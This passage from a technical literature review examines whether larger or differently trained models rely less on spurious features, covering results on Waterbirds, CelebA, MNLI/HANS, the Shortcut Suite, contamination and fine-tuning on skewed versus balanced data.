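| Waterbirds, rare groups upweighted | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| CelebA, rare groups upweighted | 25.6 | over 60 |
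| Simulated, rare groups upweighted | 28.5 | about 55 |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | about 44 | about 44 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | over 50 | over 50 |
| Simulated, ordinary training | over 48 | over 48 |

The Waterbirds model that did best on the worst group had only 90 random features, and it misclassified 17.7 per cent of that group even in training. Average error fell as model size increased on all three datasets, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

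On Waterbirds, small models also did badly on the rarest groups under ordinary training, so the extra parameters did not create the problem. Adding parameters removed most of the benefit of upweighting, and the large models performed about as they would have under ordinary training.

### Why a large model may memorise the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result as follows, here with Waterbirds as the example:

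1. A small model cannot fit every training image. If it relied on the background, it would misclassify the heavily weighted waterbirds on land, so training pushes it towards features of the bird.
2. A large model can fit any remaining image through incidental details that no other image shares. It can therefore reach zero training error in many different ways.
3. Among these solutions, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Memorising an image requires extra weight, so this is roughly the solution that memorises the fewest images.
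4. Relying on the background means memorising only the exceptions. Relying on the bird means memorising every image in which the bird is hard to recognise.
5. If the exceptions are fewer, the model uses the background. The details it memorised don't recur in new images, so it misclassifies new waterbirds on land.

Upweighting doesn't help once a model can fit every example. In the linear classifiers analysed, weighted and unweighted training then converge on the same solution.

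In a linear model, the size of the weights can be bounded. Let n be the number of training examples, m the number of minority examples and σ² the variance of the incidental details. Some solution that uses only the spurious feature has weights w with |w|² ≤ a + bm/σ², where a and b are constants. Every solution that uses only the robust feature has |w|² ≥ cn/σ² for another constant c. When m is a small enough fraction of n, the spurious solution has smaller weights than any robust one.

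Two conditions have to hold together: the majority must be large, and the spurious feature must be less noisy than the robust one. The simulated data show how they interact. There are 3,000 examples, of which 300 are exceptions. Each example has 100 robust numbers, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100. Averaging them reduces the variance to 1, and the average then has the wrong sign 15.9 per cent of the time. The 100 spurious numbers have a noise variance of only 1, so their average almost never has the wrong sign. A rough count of the examples that each strategy would leave to memorise is:

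| Simulated data | Using the spurious feature | Using the robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% exceptions | 300 | 476 |
| 50% exceptions | 1,500 | 476 |
| 10% exceptions, both features equally noisy | 681 | 476 |

The shortcut requires less memorisation only in the first row. At these noise levels, it loses that advantage once exceptions exceed about 16 per cent of the data. The count is crude because a model can combine both features, but the simulations are consistent with it. When half the examples were exceptions, overparameterised models had lower worst-group error than all the smaller ones. Making the spurious feature uninformative also eliminated the harm from increasing model size.

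Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show that the same thing can happen under ordinary training. In their toy example, a spurious feature agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time and is easier to learn than the robust one. When the examples have no incidental details, the model learns the spurious feature first, then switches to the robust one because of the exceptions. With such details, it memorises the exceptions and never switches. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a matching pattern inside trained networks, where a small portion of neurons memorises minority examples and accuracy on new ones stays poor.

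Pretrained language models don't always behave this way. Tu and colleagues' BERT kept improving on HANS while it was still fitting the high-overlap exceptions in MNLI, so it must have learned something general from them.

### Larger pretrained models under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues trained their models without group labels. They fine-tuned several families of image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT models of different depths and widths on MNLI, until training accuracy was at or near 100 per cent. They also trained versions from random starting values.

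On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell steadily as the pretrained models grew. Going from ResNet18 to ResNet152, which has about five times as many parameters, reduced the error by about 18 per cent. On two CelebA tasks, size made no clear difference. Networks trained from scratch got neither better nor worse with size on any of the datasets.

BERT followed the Waterbirds pattern on MNLI. Worst-group error fell with each increase in the pretrained model's depth or width, but hardly changed with size when BERT started from random weights. Pham and colleagues plot these results without listing the error for each size. The only MNLI figure they give for ordinary training is a worst-group accuracy of 67.5 per cent.

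LaBonte and colleagues later tested five pretrained BERT models, with 4.4, 11.2, 28.8, 41.4 and 109 million parameters, and also found that larger models did much better on the worst group of MNLI. The largest was BERT-base, so the trend comes from models that were small even in 2018.

The CelebA results cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, because the standard test set contains only 180 blond men. An accuracy near 60 per cent on that group has a margin of error of about 7 points. Marchenko and Somov (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, which compares prompts for language models. When they divided their MNLI test examples into ten random groups, 17 improvements were no longer statistically significant.

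### How both results can hold

Much of the apparent conflict between Sagawa and colleagues and Pham and colleagues comes from the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on rare groups when training upweighted those groups. Under ordinary training, they found high error on rare groups at every size, which is consistent with Pham and colleagues' finding that size does no harm. A small model that already relies on the background has low accuracy on these groups, so making it larger can't lower that accuracy much.

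The two studies also increased model size in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models all used the output of the same pretrained network, so a larger model could memorise more but had no better information about birds. Replacing ResNet18 with ResNet152 changes the pretrained network itself. If the larger network represents birds more clearly, the robust feature becomes less noisy and the model needs to memorise fewer images. This would also explain why networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, although neither study measured the noise directly.

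Pham and colleagues' conclusion has an exception. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned the five BERT models on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious feature is a mention of an identity such as a religion or gender. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. Larger models did better on the worst group only when the researchers used a suitable method to balance the two labels. Otherwise, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models got larger, even though average accuracy rose. MNLI already has equal numbers of each label, which may be why larger BERT models did better on its worst group without balancing.

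Some methods of balancing also caused harm. Drawing toxic comments more often, or giving them more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse over a long training run. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the rare comments that the model saw repeatedly. Discarding non-toxic comments until the two classes were the same size avoided the collapse. Sagawa and colleagues had a similar result on CelebA, where they cut every group to the size of the smallest and kept 3.4 per cent of the images. An overparameterised model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best small model trained on all the images.

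BERT-base never fitted all of the MNLI training data in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, so the memorisation argument, which is about models that fit all their training data, may not apply to it. A model with billions of parameters could easily fit a few thousand fine-tuning examples, so the improvement from 4 million to 109 million parameters is a poor basis for predicting how a model of that size would behave.

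Model size also has no fixed effect in newer theoretical work. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ordinary training in models built on random features, like Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds classifiers. They measure reliance on a spurious feature by replacing the robust feature with an unrelated one and checking whether predictions still follow the original label. They find that adding parameters is equivalent to changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the linear case, they prove that the penalty that gives the lowest error on data from the same source as the training data still leaves some reliance on the spurious feature. Choosing a model by its ordinary test score can therefore favour one that relies on a spurious feature, whatever its size.

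### Training with group labels

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average training loss in group g. As the model improves on one group, another may become the worst, and training then concentrates on that one. The method needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the spurious feature beforehand.

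Pham and colleagues compared their own results from ordinary training with published results for group DRO, and Bayat and colleagues made a similar comparison. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary, Pham | Group DRO, Pham | Ordinary, Bayat | Group DRO, Bayat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.5 | 84.6 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.4 | 88.3 | 47.2 | 88.3 |
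| MNLI | 67.5 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | not tested | not tested | 69.5 | 73.8 |

Group DRO did better in every comparison. The two Waterbirds results for ordinary training probably differ so much because Pham and colleagues trained to convergence, while Bayat and colleagues had group labels available for choosing the model. Group DRO's advantage is smaller for text than for images, and its score on MNLI in Bayat and colleagues' table varied by almost 5 points between runs. Sagawa and colleagues note that group DRO fails to help networks that can reach zero training error unless strong regularisation prevents them from reaching it, a limit that matters for large models.

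Training without group labels can also produce this improvement. Bayat and colleagues' own method trains helper models, records their predictions on examples they did not train on, and then puts more emphasis on the ones they got wrong. When group labels were used only to choose the final model, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.6 per cent on MNLI, nearly 7 points above ordinary training. The training data evidently contained useful information about the rare groups that ordinary training did not use.

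### Premise 1 and the case for edited data

These results support only a narrower version of Premise 1, the claim that larger or better-pretrained models generalise better from minority examples. Larger pretrained models did generalise better from them on MNLI and Waterbirds, but larger networks trained from scratch did not, and models trained with upweighting did worse as they grew. More parameters seem to help when they come with better pretrained features. This fits the finding that pretrained models lost most of their lead on HANS when the exceptions were deleted from MNLI.

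Even where the premise holds, models can still improve, as the second round of training on forgettable examples showed. Bayat and colleagues report that after ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on MNLI was about 14 points below average accuracy, and that other training methods closed part of that gap.

Neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues tested CAD. If the memorisation argument is right, CAD could help a large model in a way that upweighting can't. Upweighting repeats the same few exceptions, which a large model can memorise, whereas CAD adds new ones. If editors reversed the label of every example and left the spurious feature alone, half of the combined data would go against the original pattern, as in the 50 per cent case in the simulations, where larger models did best. Memorising would also be harder, because an original and its edited copy share most of their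 incidental details but have different labels.

This is optimistic for existing collections, because negation occurs with contradiction even more often in the edited SNLI pairs than in ordinary ones. Adding the edited pairs to MNLI could make entailments an even smaller share of the pairs that contain a negation, and a larger model would then be more likely to memorise those entailments.

### Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters

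Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared larger models in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples had an artificial pattern, then tested them on a wider range of examples. The table shows percentage accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, with the result for 10 per cent first in each cell and the result for 90 per cent second.

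| Task and pattern | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document; the answer is "no answer" | 44.2 / 12.2 | 48.2 / 13.3 | 47.2 / 7.0 |
| Following instructions; answers use a three-word vocabulary | 39.8 / 33.8 | 36.2 / 33.4 | 39.4 / 31.4 |
| Arithmetic; every answer is between 1 and 5 | 48.2 / 54.6 | 51.0 / 62.6 | 62.2 / 75.8 |
| Arithmetic; solutions contain certain common words | 46.8 / 48.2 | 53.0 / 51.2 | 65.6 / 70.6 |

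The largest model lost the most accuracy in the first two rows and gained the most in the last two. In another document task, where correct answers always came from the later part of the passage, the largest model lost 10.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 12.3. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

The collapse in the first row shows that a model with 70 billion parameters can still fail to make good use of the remaining 10 per cent of examples. This is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because nothing in the question signalled when "no answer" was correct, and the models may have learned to give the most common reply. The test also measured overall accuracy rather than accuracy on a rare group.

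The training method mattered at least as much as size. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. With DPO on the "no answer" data, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 34.8 to 33.3 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 31.3 to 25.0, while the smallest model's barely changed. DPO started with much lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, but at 90 per cent it was well above ordinary fine-tuning at every model size.

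## Shortcuts in language models that are prompted, not trained, for the task

Many developers use a large language model without fine-tuning it. They describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples. This leaves no task training set to augment, but the argument about scale still applies. If larger models rely on robust features without any training on the task, they have little to gain from CAD.

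Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide the shortcuts of prompted models into two groups. Instinctive shortcuts come from pretraining, or from later fine-tuning or post-training. For example, a model might link "not" with contradiction even when the prompt contains no solved examples. Acquired shortcuts come from the solved examples in the prompt, called demonstrations. If every positive review in the prompt mentions water, the model may start to treat "water" as a sign of praise.

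### The Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built a set of NLI tests called the Shortcut Suite. It has a standard set of 3,000 MNLI pairs and six more sets, each aimed at one shortcut:

- Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent: 3,000 HANS pairs for each, half of them entailments.
- Negation: the standard pairs, with a remark such as "and green is not red" added to the hypothesis.
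- Position: the standard pairs, with a phrase such as "red is red" repeated five times at the start or end of one sentence.
- Style: the standard pairs, with premises that a program has rewritten in the style of the Bible.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat. A zero-shot prompt contained only the task and the pair to classify, and a few-shot prompt added three solved MNLI pairs. Each also had a chain-of-thought version, with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

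One highlighted result is a 52.4-point drop in GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with few-shot prompts, from 61.7 per cent on the standard pairs to 9.3 per cent on the constituent pairs that are not entailments. It scored 96.7 per cent on the constituent pairs that are entailments, so it was labelling almost every constituent pair an entailment. Its average across the two kinds of constituent pair was 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Without demonstrations the average was 54, so GPT-3.5-Turbo could hardly tell the two kinds apart with either prompt. The demonstrations mainly made it answer "entailment" more often.

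GPT-4 did much better, with zero-shot averages of 98, 85 and 88 per cent on the three HANS sets. The negation remarks still cut its accuracy from 85.6 to 54.3 per cent. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of the added text, since the repeated phrases in the position set, which contain no negation, also cut accuracy, to 67.4 per cent.

### Size and demonstrations

The LLaMA2-Chat models can be compared by parameter count. Each cell gives accuracy on HANS entailment pairs, then accuracy on non-entailment pairs, where the shortcut fails.

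| Prompt and test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, lexical overlap | 76.9 / 40.0 | 99.0 / 42.2 | 66.9 / 40.7 |
| Zero-shot, subsequence | 72.8 / 46.4 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 61.6 / 53.8 |
| Zero-shot, constituent | 60.6 / 25.4 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| Few-shot, lexical overlap | 66.5 / 75.3 | 97.5 / 48.5 | 100.0 / 3.6 |
| Few-shot, subsequence | 53.3 / 59.5 | 87.3 / 12.4 | 99.8 / 3.1 |
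| Few-shot, constituent | 55.9 / 33.1 | 92.4 / 12.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| Step by step, lexical overlap | 71.2 / 46.0 | 59.7 / 74.6 | 74.4 / 69.7 |
| Step by step, subsequence | 62.7 / 42.1 | 52.5 / 56.8 | 69.6 / 44.7 |
| Step by step, constituent | 63.4 / 34.1 | 53.9 / 41.7 | 72.0 / 25.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Only the few-shot results, where accuracy on the non-entailment pairs falls with each increase in model size, support this. With zero-shot prompts, the 70B model did better than the 7B model on two tests and about as well on the third, and the 13B model was the outlier. Zero-shot results for the newer LLaMA3 models were mixed. On non-entailment pairs, the 70B model was more accurate than the 8B model for lexical overlap (96.8 against 89.2 per cent) but less accurate for constituents (11.1 against 40.1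 per cent).

Demonstrations may hurt a larger model because it learns more from them. Song and colleagues draw this explanation from a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that larger models, unlike smaller ones, can use additional demonstrations to learn a new relation between inputs and labels. A prompt with three demonstrations is almost certainly skewed, because any property that appears in only one of them appears with only one label. A larger model can better learn this accidental relation as well as the intended one.

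Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, skewed the demonstrations on purpose. They added a neutral word or sentence to every demonstration with one label, then added the same trigger to test examples with the other label. The fall in accuracy measures reliance on the trigger. Averaging their results for Meta's OPT models over four classification datasets and two information-extraction datasets gives these falls, in points:

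| Model | Classification, word | Classification, sentence | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

Tang and colleagues report that larger models rely more on the trigger in both kinds of task, but their results show a clear increase only for the word trigger, almost all of it from the largest model. The sentence trigger was about equally harmful at every size, and in extraction the two larger models lost less performance. Tang and colleagues also compared two sizes of GPT-2. The smaller one lost little on most tests, but its accuracy was already near chance and could hardly fall further.

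A single skewed demonstration was enough to mislead the models. With eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them misled the models more than a trigger in four.

More capable models can also resist skewed demonstrations better. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that such demonstrations misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4 on NLI. On one set of relative-clause pairs, demonstrations that linked the sentence pattern with entailment lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy but raised GPT-4's. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 models were also given a few demonstrations, and the larger models did better on HANS. Greater size evidently helps models both pick up accidental patterns and ignore them, and the balance between these effects differs between model families.

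The choice of demonstrations also matters. Yuan and colleagues replaced the MNLI demonstrations with random examples from each shortcut set, which probably included some exceptions to the shortcut. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose from 38.7 to 90.3 per cent for lexical overlap and from 9.3 to 35.0 per cent for constituents. Averaged over entailment and non-entailment pairs, accuracy was 5 to 12 points higher than with zero-shot prompting on all three HANS sets, although Yuan and colleagues judge the result worse. *DecodingTrust* likewise found that counterfactual demonstrations generally helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A few well-chosen examples in a prompt can therefore provide some of the benefit that minority examples or CAD provide in training.

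### Newer models with the nouns removed

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight newer models in November 2026 by deleting words from NLI pairs. A person often can't label a pair without its nouns, so a model that still can must be using something else, such as clues left by crowdworkers' writing habits. MNLI contains many of these clues, and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which people wrote to fool strong models, contains fewer.

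Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives the deletion:

R = 100 × (s_deleted − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s is the score and c is the score from guessing. RoBERTa's R of 72 on MNLI means that its accuracy fell from 87.8 to about 72.5 per cent, when guessing gives 33.3.

| Model | MNLI, all words | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, all words | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
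| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Model size made little difference to the share of performance kept when nouns were removed. The two OLMo models had the same training data, and the larger scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI pairs, but they kept almost the same share of their performance on MNLI without nouns. Every model that answered directly kept much more on MNLI than on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the difference comes from the datasets, not the models.

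They also corrected most of the scores for a model's tendency to favour one answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 per cent of MNLI pairs. R is 22 when calculated from its raw accuracy and 49 after the correction. The Shortcut Suite's raw scores should be read with similar caution.

The deletion test shows that a model can use the remaining clues when it has little other information, but not that it relies on them when it can read the whole sentence. A sensible person guessing the label of a garbled pair might also choose contradiction on seeing "not".

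### Contamination of the tests

A model may score well on a public challenge set because the set was in its pretraining data. It would then appear to have overcome a shortcut when it had only learned the answers. HANS is especially vulnerable to this because it has been public since 2019 and its few templates are easy to learn. Low scores on examples where the shortcut fails are therefore more trustworthy than high ones.

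Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier OLMo pretraining collection for runs of 13 words from the test pairs. They found the premises for about 72 per cent of pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI and 21 per cent of MNLI pairs. The higher figure reflects ANLI's use of Wikipedia text, since few of the long hypotheses from either dataset turned up. Models were no more robust on pairs whose premises they had probably seen. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a clear difference, some in each direction. However, an exact search can miss reworded copies, as *WinoWhat* (2025) points out.

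To avoid test items that models might have memorized, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs, mostly with premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses either in MNLI's style or without its best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. With nouns deleted, all eight tested models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. With function words such as "not" deleted instead, the advantage reversed. Memory of particular test items can't explain this pattern.

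The models could still have learned the patterns in MNLI from its training set. OLMo 3 7B scored higher on MNLI than GPT-4o did, which would be surprising for a small base model that had never trained on labelled NLI data. New test pairs don't rule this out, because the same patterns would help on new pairs in the same style. A model that researchers only prompt for a task may therefore have already trained on labelled examples of it.

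Behavioural tests can also exaggerate contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a test in which models guess missing text, and flagged 72.5 per cent of sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as memorised by six leading models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried a similar test on sentence pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43 to 70 per cent of the masked words. The rate fell to 23 to 35 per cent when they masked only words that didn't appear elsewhere in the pair, which means much of the apparent memorisation was copying.

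Familiar content can raise scores even when no answers have leaked. In *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues wrote questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions, then replaced the people, places and numbers with invented ones. When the replacements changed the answer, all nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions, with GPT-OSS-20B losing 7.0 points. The models rarely gave the real-world answer, so they were not simply reciting facts. This effect should matter less for HANS because its sentences are about unnamed doctors and actors.

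### Contrast sets

A contrast set tests a model on small groups of nearly identical examples. Experts create each group by editing an original example, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues' edited film reviews are one such set. A model that relies on a feature shared by the whole group will get some of the examples wrong.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to 350 logic questions, each with four rewrites. One rewrite reverses the answer by adding or removing a negation, and the others mostly preserve it. A model passes a question only if it answers the original and all four rewrites correctly.

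| Model | Original question | Whole family | Negation reverses the answer | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 94.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.1 | 98.0 |

The whole-family score is strict, because a model that made independent errors on only 3 per cent of questions would still fail about one family in seven, which is roughly GPT-5.4's result. Both GPT-5.4 models handled a single label-flipping negation well, and the larger one was more consistent overall. Stacked negations remained hard, and without reasoning GPT-5.4 passed only half of the families built around them. The questions come from templates, so the results are weaker evidence about shortcuts in ordinary text.

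Two recent NLI tests also suggest that larger models use more than surface clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 87.2 on the normal set and 76.9 on the hard set. Without the premises, it scored below 28 on both, worse than chance, so clues in the hypotheses can't explain its success. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) found lower accuracy when the two sentences looked alike but the first did not entail the second. For one particle, larger models generally got such pairs right, while smaller ones often failed.

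### Step-by-step reasoning as a remedy

Yuan and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts reduced reliance on shortcuts for most models. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, LLaMA2-Chat-70B beat both smaller models on seven of the ten test columns. The 13B model did best on the other three, which were the non-entailment halves of the HANS sets. With worked demonstrations, the 70B model was best on eight of the ten.

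Some of the gains came from a change in which answer the model preferred. Step-by-step prompting raised the 13B model's accuracy on non-entailment constituent pairs from 0.8 to 41.7 per cent but lowered it on entailment pairs from 95.9 to 53.9 per cent, so the average stayed at about 48 per cent. GPT-4 improved more convincingly on the same test. Its accuracy on non-entailments rose from 80.0 to 94.0 per cent with almost no loss on entailments, though it became worse on the subsequence test.

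A shortcut can also appear in a model's written reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the professor recommended the bankers and concluded that the sentences were identical.

Current models are often trained to reason, which can work better than prompting them to do so. A chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's whole-family score by 1.4 points, while its built-in reasoning raised it by 25. For GPT-5.4, built-in reasoning raised consistency on nested negation from 50 to 94 per cent but lowered it from 92 to 20 per cent on questions about "all" and "some". The model had begun to answer "Cannot be determined" to questions with a definite answer, which cancelled the gains. In the noun-deletion test, only Grok 4.7 kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI, but this result comes from one model and 400 pairs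 per dataset.

Longer reasoning sometimes leads a model to rely on spurious features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became worse. Adding 8 or 16 solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. The problem depends on the task, since the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

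The reasoning steps a model writes out are also weak evidence of which features it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a memorised pattern, but then gave the usual method of carrying digits as its explanation. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that, in reasoning models trained on other models' outputs, the choice of strategy varied with irrelevant words in the question, and that starting the answer with "Let" or "To" could change its accuracy.

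### Having robust features and using them

Larger prompted models have many of the robust features these tests require. GPT-4 classified every non-entailment lexical overlap pair correctly and got 97 per cent of the entailments right, which it could not have done by counting shared words. GPT-5.4 went from failing half of the nested negation families when answering directly to passing nearly all of them without any training on the task, so it already had the ability but did not use it reliably.

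These models do not always use robust features, and greater size alone does not ensure that they will. Which features they use depends on the demonstrations, the wording and the amount of reasoning. This weakens the case for using CAD to teach a large model which features determine a label, but CAD may still help the model use features it has already learned. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers some support from models that answer questions about images. It tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on those patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved results on patterns the training had not covered, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

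## Fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on skewed and balanced data

Fine-tuning can push a language model towards a shortcut even when the model could do the task without it. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which a misleading pattern held 95 per cent of the time, then reversed the pattern in the test. The models were Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Mistral (7 and 12 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion).

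In the first task, the model grades a solution to a mathematics problem as correct or incorrect. The input ends with a user saying that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that they are unsure. In the training data, "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95 per cent of incorrect solutions and 5 per cent of correct ones. In the second task, the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. In this task's training data, 95 per cent of attorneys were men and 95 per cent of paralegals were women.

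The scores are AUROC values. On the grading task, AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost upside down. These are averages over the six models, which learned to predict only the label:

| Training data | Test data | Math grading | Occupation |
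|---|---|---|---|
| 95% follow the pattern | same pattern | 0.964 | 0.992 |
| 95% follow the pattern | no pattern | 0.583 | 0.793 |
| 95% follow the pattern | pattern reversed | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| balanced | pattern reversed | 0.791 | 0.945 |

With the pattern reversed, models trained on the skewed data graded 6.4 per cent of the solutions correctly, and models trained on balanced data graded 71.5 per cent correctly. On the biographies, accuracy was 38.6 per cent after skewed training and 86.3 per cent after balanced training. Matton and colleagues also trained models to predict the input text as well as the label, and these did slightly worse on both reversed tests.

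The balanced training sets were no larger than the skewed ones. Each math set had 3,500 solutions, one correct and one incorrect for each of 1,750 problems, and only the opinions attached to them differed between sets. Each occupation set had 2,000 biographies. The source data contained training biographies of only 173 male paralegals, so Matton and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus create more by changing the gender in other biographies.

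The comparison is therefore a size-matched test of label-preserving edits, not of CAD. But it shows how much a model can gain when the training data no longer link the shortcut to the label, which is also the goal of CAD.

### Almost nothing but the opinion

A classifier that ranked solutions by the opinion alone would score 0.05 on the reversed math test. It would rank a pair correctly without guessing only when both solutions broke the reversed pattern, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of pairs. The opinions would tie in another 9.5 per cent of pairs, and guessing would get half of those right. If the classifier instead used the mathematics to settle every tie correctly, it would score just under 0.10.

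The six models averaged 0.077, which is between those two figures. They graded almost entirely by opinion and used the solution for little more than breaking ties. On the biographies, their figure was 0.378, far above that range, so they must have used the description of the person's work as well as gender.

Matton and colleagues report only averages over the six models, so their results can't show whether the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one. AUROC can't be negative, so if the six math scores average 0.077, none can exceed about 0.46. Even the models with 12 billion parameters therefore ranked the math solutions worse than chance. The occupation average doesn't rule out large differences between sizes.

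### From a quarter of exceptions to none

Matton and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker patterns. Each test reversed the pattern at the strength it had in training, so the tests also get harder as the pattern gets stronger. The second column gives the score from using the shortcut alone.

| Training examples that follow the pattern | Shortcut alone | Math grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
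| 50% (no pattern) | 0.50 | 0.783 | 0.950 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.837 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.378 |

When 75 per cent of the training examples fit the shortcut, the data still contained about 875 math exceptions and 500 occupation exceptions. Models trained on balanced data scored 0.790 and 0.947 on the same tests, so the models trained on skewed data still used the shortcut even when a quarter of their examples were exceptions.

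At the other extreme, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, put a fixed marker at the start of every negative film review in the training data and no positive one. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters classified about 88 per cent of test reviews correctly. Afterwards it got about 51 per cent right on a test where the marker was equally common in both classes. It was right on roughly 92 per cent of the reviews that fitted the marker rule and 10 per cent of those that didn't. The training reviews still expressed opinions that the model could already recognise, but following the marker never gave a wrong answer during training.

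### What the exceptions did and did not teach

When 95 per cent of the training examples followed the pattern, switching to a balanced dataset of the same size raised Matton and colleagues' average AUROC by 0.57 on the biographies and 0.71 on the math. The models had therefore learned much less from the few exceptions than they did from balanced data. This is consistent with Premise 1, which is only that stronger models learn more from minority examples than weaker ones do.

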